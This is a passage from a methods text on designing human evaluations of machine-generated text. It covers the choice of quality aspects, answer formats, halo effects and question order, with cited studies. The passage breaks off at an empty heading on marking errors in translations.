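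Belz and Thomson call a quality a feature if having more of it can make a text better or worse, depending on the purpose. Their example is specificity, but similarity also fits, since an exact copy of the comparison text scores highest on meaning, style and wording. If researchers asked only how close a rewrite was to its original, a system that returned every text unchanged would score highest.

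How to use similarity ratings depends on the task. A translation or formal rewrite must keep the original meaning, so annotators can treat lost or added meaning as a fault. They also need a separate question about whether the text changed as the prompt requested. For an open-ended prompt, where the reference is only one of many good answers, researchers can report similarity to the reference as a description of the output but should be wary of counting it as quality.

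### What the three aspects leave out

A text can score well on fluency, relevance and similarity and still be false. For example, an invented medical claim can be fluent, answer the question and match an author's style. Comparing a text's meaning with that of another text reveals false statements only where the other text covers the same point and is correct.

Whether to add a question about accuracy depends partly on what readers will do with the text. Someone who asks about a drug dose may act on the answer, so researchers who compare medical answers without asking about accuracy could recommend the more dangerous system. For a birthday poem, the question would usually waste annotators' time.

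Annotators also have to be able to answer a question about accuracy. Without a source, relevant knowledge or enough time, they can only judge whether a claim sounds right. If researchers can't pay for proper checks of every text, checking a random sample is better than asking everyone for an impression. They should then make clear that the other results do not cover accuracy. If a pilot shows that the systems make almost no errors on the chosen prompts, the question will produce mostly ties.

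A question about accuracy should specify whether annotators are to check the text against its source or against the facts. If a news article gives the wrong date and a summary repeats it, the summary is faithful to its source but false. Popp and colleagues asked about these separately, as "context adherence" and "correctness". Whitehouse and colleagues kept facts out of the fluency question and wrote separate prompts for them, but their factuality scale also covers completeness and local relevance, so a low score could mean that a response was wrong or merely incomplete.

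The three aspects also leave out completeness, tone and usefulness. Accuracy deserves the most attention because it is the easiest to overlook. Readers often notice when an answer is incomplete but may not notice when it is false.

### Deriving the aspects from ratings

Researchers can use factor analysis to find the aspects in annotators' ratings instead of choosing them in advance. Annotators rate texts on many scales, and the researchers look for scales whose ratings rise and fall together. If texts that score high on "precise" also score high on "complete", both scales may reflect one underlying quality, or factor. A scale's loading shows how closely its ratings follow the factor.

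Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, did this for machine translations and summaries. They reduced the number of scales in stages:

1. Linguists helped to compile about 40 pairs of opposite adjectives for each task, such as "simple–complicated", based on common errors in the texts.
2. In a small preliminary study, participants tried all the pairs and said how helpful each one was. About 20 remained.
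3. In the main study, 350 people completed the survey on translations and 425 the one on summaries, placing each text on a seven-point scale between the two adjectives.
4. The researchers removed pairs that were redundant or did not belong clearly to one factor. Eight pairs remained for each task, in four factors.
5. They kept the pair with the highest loading on each factor, leaving four pairs.

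For translations, the four factors were precision, complexity, grammaticality and transparency. For summaries, they were linguistic logic, complexity, clarity and predictability. Only complexity appeared in both, which is a reason to pilot a set of questions before reusing it for a different task.

Pham and colleagues then collected new ratings with only the four pairs. After they removed outliers, these ratings correlated at about 0.8 with those from the longer form. Different people would have given somewhat different ratings even on the same form, so the correlation may understate how well the short form works. The averages also matched, except for complexity in translations, where they differed by half a point on the seven-point scale. The researchers could not tell whether the shorter form or the change of participants caused this difference.

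This is good evidence that four well-chosen scales can replace about 20, but weaker evidence that text quality has four parts. In each task, two of the factors are each based on a single adjective pair, and the first factor accounts for more than half of the variation. A halo effect could produce a large first factor, as it could have produced the overlapping ratings in HUMAINE's pilot.

Factor analysis also can't find a quality that nobody asked about. Participants were told to ignore content as far as possible, so accuracy was unlikely to emerge as a factor. The adjectives came from errors in older systems, including translation systems from 2019, and newer models may have other faults. The method is useful for cutting redundant questions, but researchers still have to decide which qualities matter.

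### Ratings, comparisons and yes-or-no questions

Ratings have been the most common answer format. Howcroft and colleagues counted 207 evaluations in which annotators scored one text at a time and 72 in which they compared texts. In another 48, annotators said how far they agreed with a statement such as "This text is fluent".

Many researchers prefer comparisons because they expect people to agree more often about which of two texts is better than about a score. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The annotators judged the quality of responses to 720 prompts in both formats, at different times. For scores, they rated each response from 1 to 5. For comparisons, they saw two responses, picked the better one, if either was better, and said how much better it was.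 Two people judged each item.

Annotators agreed about as much on the ratings as on the comparisons. Weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. The first figure measures agreement about a single response, while the second measures agreement about the gap between two. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into preferences, the kappas were 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons. They had deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the result may not hold for a well-defined aspect such as fluency.

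The format did affect individual answers. The preference implied by an annotator's ratings matched the same annotator's direct choice in only 60% of cases. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and annotators switched to the other response in about 12% of cases. Some of this disagreement is ordinary inconsistency. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed about a third of their answers even when the format stayed the same, so the format may have added little.

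Popp and colleagues compared the costs of four formats by assigning five people to each and having them judge eight texts from four language models. They also gathered written comments and interviewed everyone. The last two columns below show their estimates of how many people a full study of the eight texts would need and what it would cost at €12 an hour.

| Format | Each person's task | Average time | People needed | Cost |
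|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 8 texts, 10 qualities | 26 min | 13 | €69 |
| Yes, no or don't know | 8 texts, 10 qualities | 33 min | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best and worst of four | 28 sets, 14 for each of 2 qualities | 38 min | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise comparison | 28 pairs, 10 qualities | 61 min | 187 | €2,297 |

The design exaggerates how much time ratings save. Comparing every text with every other produces 28 pairs, so each annotator in the pairwise group made 280 judgements, while each in the rating group made only 80. A comparison took about 13 seconds on average and a rating about 20. A study of two systems needs only one comparison per prompt, against two ratings, so comparisons could well be faster.

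The estimates of how many people each format needs are also shaky, because they come from five people per format. Some of the texts were gibberish (one was little more than the letters A to E), and people would be able to tell those from a real answer in almost any format. GPT-4 ranked first in all four formats, but the order of the other three models changed.

The yes-or-no format had a clearer weakness. Two of its five participants complained that they couldn't give an answer in between, and the format could not separate four of the eight texts on fluency. All four got five yeses out of five, while the rating group's averages for them ranged from 4.0 to 5.0, though some of that spread is probably noise. Researchers will learn little about current systems from a yes-or-no question about fluency if nearly every text passes. The format works better for checking minimum requirements, such as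 whether a rewrite has dropped a fact from the original.

Pairwise questions are a sensible default for comparing two systems on fluency, relevance or similarity. Ratings are worth adding if researchers also need to know whether either text is good enough. The annotators for MENLO saw two responses side by side and scored each one, which gives both absolute scores and an implied preference. However, equal scores can hide a slight preference, as with any preference inferred from ratings.

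Aspect questions should normally allow ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators had no preference in 20% of comparisons. In the Norwegian study, annotators judged the two most fluent models equal in a third of their comparisons, and forcing a choice would have added a lot of guesses to the data. But annotators need to know how large a difference has to be before it counts. The Norwegian guidelines are unclear on this. Under them, even small improvements in fluency should influence the decision, yet "equally fluent" covers minor differences that don't clearly favour either response. An instruction such as "choose a tie only if you would struggle to point to a difference" would make the threshold clear. When judging accuracy or an unfamiliar author's style, annotators also need a separate "can't tell" option.

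## Keeping the answer to one question from shaping the others

Annotators can understand every question and still let one answer affect another. In the bread example, output A has perfect grammar but digresses to dried yeast. The digression may annoy an annotator so much that they mark A down for fluency as well as relevance. The developer would then see two faults instead of one, and might try to fix grammar that was already correct.

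### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Army officers had rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings were more strongly correlated than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could be. For three of the raters, the average correlation was 0.31 between physique and intelligence and 0.39 between physique and leadership. Thorndike concluded that officers thought of a man as generally good or generally poor and let this affect every rating. His argument depends on an assumption about how strongly physique and intelligence are really correlated.

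Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, avoided that assumption with an experiment. They filmed two interviews with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Each of the 118 students watched one interview. Those who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the films, but his face and accent were the same.

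The students didn't notice the effect. Those who saw the cold version said that disliking the instructor had not affected their view of his accent. They believed instead that his accent and other traits had made them like him less. Telling annotators to be objective may therefore not be enough.

Researchers can run a similar experiment with texts by showing two groups the same answer under different prompts, only one of which it addresses, and asking both groups to rate its fluency. The words are identical, so any real difference in the fluency scores must come from the prompt. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) uses distractor items for a related test.

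### Why a correlation is not enough

Most studies have only the ordinary answers to work with. Suppose system A wins 60% of pairs on fluency and 60% on relevance, with no ties. If the two answers are independent, A wins both in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the pairs and B wins both in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the same system wins both in 52% of pairs. If the observed figure is 85%, the answers are not independent.

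That doesn't prove a halo effect. A stronger model usually writes better sentences and also sticks closer to the prompt, so its texts may be good in several ways. The questions may also overlap, for example if annotators count padding against both fluency and relevance. And an annotator who likes short texts may honestly find them both easier to read and more to the point.

To learn how much of the match between the answers comes from asking the questions together, researchers also have to ask them separately. Suppose one group judges fluency and a different group judges relevance for the same pairs. Each group still gives A 60% of the wins, but the two answers now favour the same text in only 70% of pairs. That is 18 points above the 52% baseline, compared with 33 points when the same people answered both questions. Random mistakes don't explain the 15-point drop, because they would lower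 both match rates alike. Personal taste could still explain some of it, because it links the two answers only when the same person gives both.

Researchers who have several annotators per pair can make a rough version of this check without collecting more answers, by comparing one person's fluency answer with another person's relevance answer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* makes similar use of other people's aspect answers. Comparing across annotators misses any halo effect they share. If output A's digression makes everyone think less of its grammar, the fluency and relevance answers will match whichever two people the researcher compares.

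### RankME: one task or three

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, collected answers both ways. Their texts were short restaurant descriptions that three systems had written from lists of facts, such as a name, a price range and a location. They took 100 descriptions from each system, and three crowd workers judged each description on three criteria:

- naturalness: could a native speaker have produced it?
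- informativeness: does it include all the useful information from the list?
- quality: how good is it overall, considering grammar, fluency, adequacy and "other important factors"?

Naturalness is another name for fluency, and informativeness is close to similarity in meaning to the source, which here is a list of facts. In one arrangement, workers saw the list and answered all three questions in a single task. In the other, each question was a separate task, and workers who judged naturalness did not see the list.

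The researchers tried both arrangements with three answer formats. The first was an ordinary six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which workers compare each text with a reference sentence that has a fixed score, and give the text double that score if it seems twice as good. The third, RankME, adds a ranking by having workers also score the systems' texts relative to each other.

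| Criteria | Format | Correlation, one task | Correlation, separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| | Magnitude estimation | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| | RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| | Magnitude estimation | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| | RankME | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | Six-point scale | 0.15 | −0.18 |
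| | Magnitude estimation | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| | RankME | 0.09 | −0.08 |

Separating the tasks removed the correlation between naturalness and quality in all three formats. However, the two narrow questions about naturalness and informativeness had hardly correlated before. Most of the carry-over seems to have been between naturalness and the overall question about quality.

Naturalness and quality scores should correlate a little, because the quality question tells workers to consider grammar and fluency, so a correlation of zero is suspiciously low. Perhaps most of the descriptions were natural enough that missing facts decided the quality score. None of the formats produced a clear order of all three systems on naturalness, which fits this explanation.

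The correlation between informativeness and quality rose instead of falling. Novikova and colleagues assume the two stayed closely related because annotators could see the list of facts in both tasks. If they are right, what annotators can see may matter more than whether the questions share a page. This experiment can't show whether that is true, because the researchers separated the tasks and hid the list at the same time. They would have needed another group that judged naturalness in a separate task with the list visible.

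The agreement between workers is better evidence of a halo effect. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if workers give each text similar scores and near 0 if their scores have nothing in common. On the six-point scale, agreement in the single task was only 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality, yet the two sets of scores correlated at 0.54. Real differences between the texts can't easily explain that correlation, since they should also have made workers agree. It could come from a general impression that varied from worker to worker, but it could also come from a habit of scoring everything high or low, or from personal opinions about grammar that workers properly took into account when judging quality.

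Agreement rose in eight of nine cases when the tasks were separate. With the RankME format, it rose from 0.11 to 0.42 for naturalness and from 0.10 to 0.68 for quality. It fell only for informativeness on the six-point scale, from 0.93 to 0.78. More consistent answers are a good reason to separate the questions, whatever the cause of the correlations. Novikova and colleagues have published the ratings and task instructions, so other researchers can look for the cause.

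The paper gives no figure for the added cost, but the extra reading is easy to estimate. On the six-point scale, three workers rate each of 300 descriptions. This takes 900 readings if each worker answers all the questions and 2,700 if each question is a separate task, with 2,700 answers either way. The extra reading takes little time when the text is a sentence or two, but with essays it would take up most of the budget.

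### Hiding the input in the E2E challenge

The three systems came from the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition whose organizers used the same arrangement on a larger scale. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) compared 21 systems, including their own baseline. Crowd workers ranked five descriptions of the same restaurant at a time. Workers ranking quality could see the list of facts, but those ranking naturalness could not. The organizers did not ask about informativeness, because the human-written training texts often left out facts too.

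A system called Sheff2 came first on naturalness but was in the bottom two on quality. One list of facts described Clowns, a coffee shop near All Bar One that customers had rated 3 out of 5. Sheff2 wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." The English is fine, but Clowns isn't a pub and the rating is missing. One worker gave this sentence 20 points for quality and gave two complete descriptions 100 each. Across a larger set of Sheff2's descriptions, human checkers found that only 26% covered the facts perfectly.

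Workers who had seen the facts might have marked Sheff2 down for naturalness too. Dušek and colleagues had no group that judged naturalness with the facts visible, so the size of any such effect is unknown. Sheff2 may also have done well because its descriptions averaged only 17 words, against 24 for the human-written ones, which left fewer places for mistakes. These systems are long out of date, but today's models can also write fluent sentences that are wrong.

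The evaluation cost $314 for 7,218 rankings, or about four cents each. Paying annotators more fairly, at the €12 an hour that Popp and colleagues assumed, would raise the total to about €1,440 if each ranking took one minute. Many research groups could still afford that.

Annotators need to see the prompt to judge relevance, so hiding it wouldn't work for that question. Even fluency sometimes needs context, because "By the door, around half past two" looks like a broken sentence until the annotator sees the question it answers.

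### Experts with long documents

A long document's layout and headings can influence how annotators rate everything else in it, because they see them while judging the rest. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied machine-written literature reviews in ten academic fields. Its experts had a PhD in the field or were completing one. In the main part of the study, 22 of them made 1,100 comparisons between two reviews of the same topic, judging the outline, content and references.

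| Aspects | Same winner on both |
|---|---|
| Outline and content | 69.4% |
| Outline and references | 58.3% |
| Content and references | 55.6% |

Guo and colleagues think that section titles and headings influenced the experts' view of the content. They argue that if experts judged the content by itself, their judgments would match those on each of the other aspects at close to the chance rate. That assumption seems too strong, since a system that plans a review well may also fill it with better material. They suggest hiding everything but the content while experts judge it, though they have not tried this.

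The time spent makes their explanation more believable. The experts' total workload was about 14 hours, or at most 46 seconds per comparison. Human-written reviews in the dataset average nearly 14,000 words, and one system's reviews were about four times as long. Experts could hardly have judged the content of such documents in that time, and headings are among the few things they could have taken in.

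A match rate as low as 55.6% could mean that experts judged content and references separately, or that they were mostly guessing about one of them, since coin tosses would match in about half of all pairs. Measuring agreement between experts on each aspect would help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers who lower a correlation should check that agreement between annotators has not fallen too.

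### Telling annotators what to ignore

*MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines separate tasks with explicit instructions. Its annotators compare video clips of the building game Minecraft, most of them generated by AI systems, on ten aspects, such as whether a building stays the same after the players look away. Each task covers one aspect and has a "Focus" and an "Ignore" instruction. When judging the building, annotators focus on its layout, outline, openings and roof, and ignore general image quality unless it makes the building hard to recognize. They can answer A, B, tie or "Cannot Judge".

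Three annotators judged each of 300 comparisons. Among the three AI systems, one came first or joint first on eight aspects and another led on the remaining two, so annotators did not favour the same system every time. Every annotator received the instructions, so the study can't show whether they kept one answer from influencing another. Each annotator also judged all ten aspects, so even with the systems' names hidden, they could have recognized a system's visual style and carried an opinion of it from one task to the next.

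A fluency question about texts can include the same kind of instruction, such as the list of things to ignore suggested earlier. The instruction is worth including because it makes clear what the question means and takes only a few seconds to read. It may do less to reduce the halo effect, because annotators can't deliberately ignore an influence they haven't noticed. The students who disliked the cold instructor's accent, for example, didn't know that his manner had influenced them.

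### A judge that never sees its other answers

Answers can correlate strongly even if the judge has no memory of the other questions. In *Apertus*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe preparing training data for Apertus 1.5, an open language model from a group of Swiss institutions. They had another language model score responses on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, with a separate prompt for each. They tested how closely the scores correlated on about 60,800 prompts, each with responses from a pool of 30 models.

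The correlations between aspects ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. Some of this came from easy prompts and strong models, which raise all four scores at once. To remove these effects, the researchers adjusted every score:

adjusted score = score − average for the prompt − average for the model + overall average

Suppose a response scores 4.0 for helpfulness. Responses to that prompt average 3.0, the model that wrote it averages 4.2, and the average of all responses is 3.5. The adjusted score is 4.0 − 3.0 − 4.2 + 3.5 = 0.3, so the response is slightly better than expected from that model on that prompt. After this adjustment, the correlations still ranged from 0.64 to 0.75.

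Priming can't be the cause, because the judge had seen no earlier question. A halo effect could be, if something like a confident tone raised the score on each question. But the aspects also overlap by definition. Under the helpfulness instructions, responses with "significant inaccuracies" get the lowest score, so a false response loses marks for both helpfulness and truthfulness. Asking the questions separately doesn't remove this overlap.

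The researchers decided that scoring a single aspect was a safe simplification, and chose helpfulness for a later stage of training. That may have been reasonable for their purpose, but a correlation of 0.7 means that the aspects share only about half their variation. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can put substance above style, the judge picked the better response 80.4% of the time when scoring truthfulness and 67.9% when scoring helpfulness.

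These results are about a model. Separate tasks could help human annotators more, because people remember their earlier answers and get tired of long forms.

### Comparing the remedies by cost

The extra time needed to ask questions separately depends mostly on how long the texts take to read. If annotators need two minutes to read a pair and 20 seconds to answer each of four questions, asking all four together takes 3 minutes 20 seconds. Asking them separately takes 9 minutes 20 seconds if the pair has to be read again for each question.

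| Arrangement | Annotator time per pair | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions together | 3 min 20 s | – | Halo and priming effects |
| The same, with "ignore" instructions | About 3 min 20 s | Confusion about what counts | Influences that annotators don't notice |
| Fluency first, with the prompt and reference hidden | About 3 min 20 s | Relevance and similarity affecting fluency | Fluency affecting the later answers |
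| Same annotators, a separate session for each question | Up to 9 min 20 s | Most priming | Annotators may remember the texts, or not come back |
| Different annotators for each question | 9 min 20 s | Priming and the effects of personal taste | A halo effect that comes from the text itself |

Using a separate annotator for each question takes nearly three times as long here as having one annotator answer them all. If a pair took ten seconds to read and each of the four questions took ten seconds to answer, it would take only 60% longer, at 80 seconds instead of 50. But if nobody answers more than one question about a pair, the researcher can't see how any individual weighs fluency against relevance.

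Hiding the prompt until annotators have judged fluency is probably the best value, because it needs no extra annotators and only a small change to the form. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* used much the same order. Separate sessions are harder to recommend for long texts, because they cost nearly as much as separate annotators and people may still remember what they thought of a text.

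Researchers can also test whether they need full separation. Asking everything together for 1,000 pairs takes about 56 hours in this example. Having separate groups judge fluency and relevance for a random 200 of those pairs adds about 16 hours, and 200 pairs are enough to detect a fall in the match rate from 85% to 70%. If the rate hardly changes, the questions can stay together as long as annotators judge fluency before they see the prompt. If it falls sharply and annotators agree with each other at least as well as before, full separation is worth the extra reading time in the main study.

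## Asking for the overall preference after the other questions

In the bread example, the annotator judged fluency, relevance and similarity before choosing an overall winner. WebGPT's seven steps also ended with the overall comparison, and Wadden and colleagues asked for it last in their study of search suggestions. Judging the qualities that the researcher picked may help annotators notice a fault they would otherwise have missed, or it may lead them to give grammar more weight than they would as ordinary readers.

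A study in which everyone answers in the same order can't distinguish between these possibilities. In one of Wadden and colleagues' comparisons, annotators preferred the same system in 88% of cases on comprehensiveness, 71% on interestingness and 86% on overall usefulness. In another, the figures were 75%, 64% and 73%. Overall usefulness was two percentage points below comprehensiveness both times. People exploring a topic may want a good overview, but these annotators had also just been thinking about comprehensiveness. Measuring how much that affected their overall judgment would require a group that never saw the other questions.

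### One group for errors, another for quality

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used two such groups. They collected 900 responses to prompts asking for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some responses were written by people and the rest by four language models of the time. One group of crowd workers marked whether each response contained each of ten types of error, including bad grammar, irrelevant material, refusing a reasonable request, false statements and misrepresenting the request. The other group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Nobody could join both groups.

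Checking for errors paid 60p per pair of responses and rating quality paid 30p. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical error check took less than three minutes and a typical rating less than a minute and a half. For the error check, workers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but three minutes leaves little time for that.

The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. They used lasso regression, which gives every error type a weight and reduces small weights to zero. Six of the ten types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals had the largest weight, while false statements and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones.

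The four types with no weight were also the rarest. Workers found fluency errors in only about 1% of responses, so the result is almost no evidence about whether people care about fluency. Lasso reduces the weights of rare errors the most. In its usual form, at the setting the researchers used, it gives no weight to an error found in 1% of responses unless that error lowers the score by about a full point. Rarity doesn't explain the low weight of false statements, however. Workers found those in 6% of responses and refusals in only 2%, so Lasso should have reduced the weight of refusals more.

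A low weight on accuracy could mean that people don't mind false statements, or that they don't notice them. If people would mind false statements but don't notice them, asking about accuracy before the overall question could improve their judgement.

### Good responses under the wrong prompt

Asking about accuracy helps only if annotators can judge it separately from everything else. Hosking and colleagues tested this with distractor items, in which one of the two responses came from the same model but answered a different prompt. Workers rated the misplaced response lower in over 97% of cases, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

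The workers were right to mark these responses down for relevance, and they didn't mark them down for repetition or refusal. But they also reported more false statements and self-contradictions, although neither should depend on the prompt. The instructions had said that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which workers formed an early opinion of the whole response and then expected to find errors in it.

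Some of the extra "false" marks may have been reasonable. Suppose the prompt asks for a description of a toaster and the response describes a kettle that holds two litres. A worker could fairly mark that as false because it is a wrong description of the toaster. An example in the instructions would settle such cases, and researchers could check for this problem by analysing the how-to guides separately from the product descriptions.

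### Confident wording and missed errors

A response's tone can also affect which errors people find. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had models write 1,500 responses, some under hidden instructions to sound cautious, authoritative, simple or complex. Crowd workers again checked for errors. The researchers checked a subset of 300 for each error type, and these checks are the paper's "expert" judgements. The figures below leave out refusals.

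| Instruction to the model | False statements, according to crowd workers | False statements, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short words, simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Long words, technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported fewer false statements than the researchers did in every style, and the gap was widest for confident responses. In those, the crowd reported about one error for every 11 expected from the researchers' rate, compared with more than one for every two in cautious responses. A developer relying on the crowd's answers would conclude that an authoritative tone makes a model more accurate, while the researchers' answers suggest that it makes the model less accurate.

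The researchers' own error rates are rough. If they split the 300 responses evenly, each style had about 60, with about six errors in the cautious style and 14 in the authoritative style. Cautious responses were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between the crowd workers' and researchers' rates is much too large to be chance, though the researchers knew what they were looking for and may have been stricter.

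The researchers' method of combining answers probably hid some errors too. In the first experiment, they took the most common of four answers for each response, so one worker who checked the facts would usually be outvoted by three who didn't. If each worker has a 30% chance of spotting a particular false statement, at least three of the four will spot it only 8% of the time.

Overall quality scores also correlated with how assertive a response seemed (0.68). People may prefer confident responses, or they may perceive good responses as more confident. Either way, asking about accuracy first won't correct an overall preference for confident answers if annotators miss errors because the answers sound confident.

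### What changed when the overall score came last

The workers who checked for errors also gave each response an overall score at the end. Hosking and colleagues compared these scores with those from a group that had rated only quality. Almost every type of error correlated more strongly with the overall score when the same people had checked for errors first. They conclude that the checking had a priming effect.

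That is probably right, but the two groups also contain different workers. A worker who wrongly believes that a date is false will mark an error and lower the overall score, even without priming. A worker in the other group may not share that belief. To isolate priming, researchers could compare both groups' overall scores with error marks from a third group.

Even if priming caused the whole change, that wouldn't show that the later scores were better. The scores moved closer to a list of errors, which can leave out things readers value, such as warmth or a useful example. The error marks were also unreliable, so an overall score that closely follows them will reflect their mistakes too, including annotators' tendency to trust confident responses. People who have just marked three errors may also feel they ought to give a low score, whatever they thought of the response.

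The effect on the systems' average scores was small.

| Source of the responses | Average from people who rated quality only | Average from people who checked for errors first |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Human-written references | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

The top two systems changed places, and the human-written references fell from third to last. However, the largest change was only 0.13 on a five-point scale, with about 180 responses from each source, so chance could explain much of the reordering. In the second experiment, the five models ranked in the same order on both sets of scores. A researcher who only wants a ranking may therefore lose little by asking the overall question last. Question order matters more for training a reward model, because the model learns from individual scores and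 comes to favor whatever qualities raise them.

### General questions after specific ones

Survey researchers studied the same problem long before anyone compared chatbots. *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, by Schwarz, Strack and Mai, examined the order of a specific question, about satisfaction with a marriage or relationship, and a general one, about satisfaction with life. The answers correlated at 0.32 when the general question came first and at 0.67 when the specific one did, presumably because people who had just thought about their relationship drew on it when judging their life.

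The correlation fell to 0.18 when a short introduction presented the two questions as a pair. Schwarz and colleagues attribute this to the rules of ordinary conversation. People who have just described their marriage may think a question about their life refers to everything else in it. But the introduction no longer had this effect when three specific questions came first, about work, leisure and the relationship. People then seem to have taken the general question as a request to sum up.

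The same ambiguity could affect a form that asks about fluency and then about quality. Some annotators might leave fluency out of the second answer because they have already judged it. They are less likely to do this if the form asks about several aspects first, and the wording of the final question can rule it out: "Taking everything into account, including the qualities you have just judged, which text is better?"

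However, the original result did not replicate when *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the basic comparison with more than 7,000 people in many countries. The correlation was slightly lower when the relationship question came first, the opposite of the original finding. The conversational explanation is still useful for spotting unclear wording, but the old correlations are not a sound basis for predicting how much question order will change a text evaluation.

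### When analysing a choice makes it worse

An annotator who answers aspect questions has to break an impression into parts, and some psychologists think this can spoil the impression. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students judge strawberry jams. Some first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about something unrelated. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.11 with trained tasters' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

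The proposed explanation is that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preference to fit them. Someone may like a jam for its balance of flavours but find it easier to write about how lumpy it is.

A second experiment, in which 243 students chose psychology courses, is closer to a study with aspect questions. AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, describes three groups. One only read about nine courses, another wrote down reasons for and against taking them, and the third stopped at each piece of information to rate whether it made them more or less likely to take the course. The "experts" were students who had already taken the courses. The choices of both groups that analyzed the courses matched expert opinion less well than those of the group that only read, and the choices of the group that rated every piece of information matched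 least well.

Wilson and Schooler think that judging many attributes made the courses seem more alike, because every option has something for and against it. If the same happens with texts, asking aspect questions first should produce more ties and more slight preferences. Hosking and colleagues' averages fit this idea only weakly. The gap between the best and worst systems was 0.30 points among people who only rated quality and 0.27 among those who checked for errors first. In the second experiment, the gaps were 0.33 and 0.25.

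The jam result may not apply directly to texts. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their views, so they relied on memory, while annotators normally have both texts in front of them and can reread them. The MIT Press Reader mentions an early version in which five students gave reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to support a conclusion.

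Agreement with experts is also a questionable test of a preference, since there is nothing wrong with liking a jam that professional tasters don't. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used people's own later satisfaction instead. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, two of famous paintings and three with humorous pictures. About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Everyone then privately chose one to take home. Twenty of the 21 women who had not given reasons took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

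About 25 days later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than those who hadn't. The researchers argue that giving reasons had temporarily changed their taste, which then returned to normal. But among women who chose a painting, those who had given reasons were also less satisfied, so the change in choice can't be the whole explanation, though the groups were small.

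Later tests gave little support to a stronger claim, that people choose better when they are distracted and decide unconsciously. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment with almost 400 participants in which about 60% chose the best option, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered at once. The jam and poster studies tested the effect of giving reasons, so this result doesn't refute them, but it is a reason to distrust small experiments that seem to show thinking is harmful.

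The danger is probably greatest for texts that people judge by taste. An annotator who first rates two poems for clarity and relevance may then choose the clearer poem over the more moving one. A similar problem seems unlikely with a drug dose, because an annotator's first impression is no guide to whether the number is right.

Wilson and colleagues also report earlier work in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while well-informed people did not. Annotators judging an unfamiliar kind of text may be similarly easy to sway.

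### Delaying the overall judgement

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) discuss business decisions such as whether to buy a company. They recommend choosing the important aspects in advance, assessing each one separately on its own facts, and leaving the overall judgement until all the assessments are complete. Otherwise, they argue, people form an early impression and interpret everything else to fit it.

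Kahneman used a similar method in the 1950s to interview recruits for the Israeli army, as he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers scored six traits one at a time, and only then closed their eyes and gave an overall score. The six scores combined predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old free-form interviews, and the final intuitive score did about as well as the six.

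That evidence includes an outside measure of who was right, which Hosking and colleagues' comparison lacks. But the interviewers also asked different questions in the new interviews, so the delay may explain only part of the improvement. Researchers comparing texts usually can't wait a few months to learn which one was better. For some texts, such as instructions, they could get closer to an outside measure by giving each version to different people and recording how many complete the task.

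The method also relies on annotators judging each aspect independently. If they like a text from the first sentence and then answer every aspect question in its favour, asking for the overall preference last achieves little. Having different annotators judge each aspect would help, but whoever gives the overall preference would then have to see other people's answers, which could influence that preference.

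### Marking errors before scoring translations

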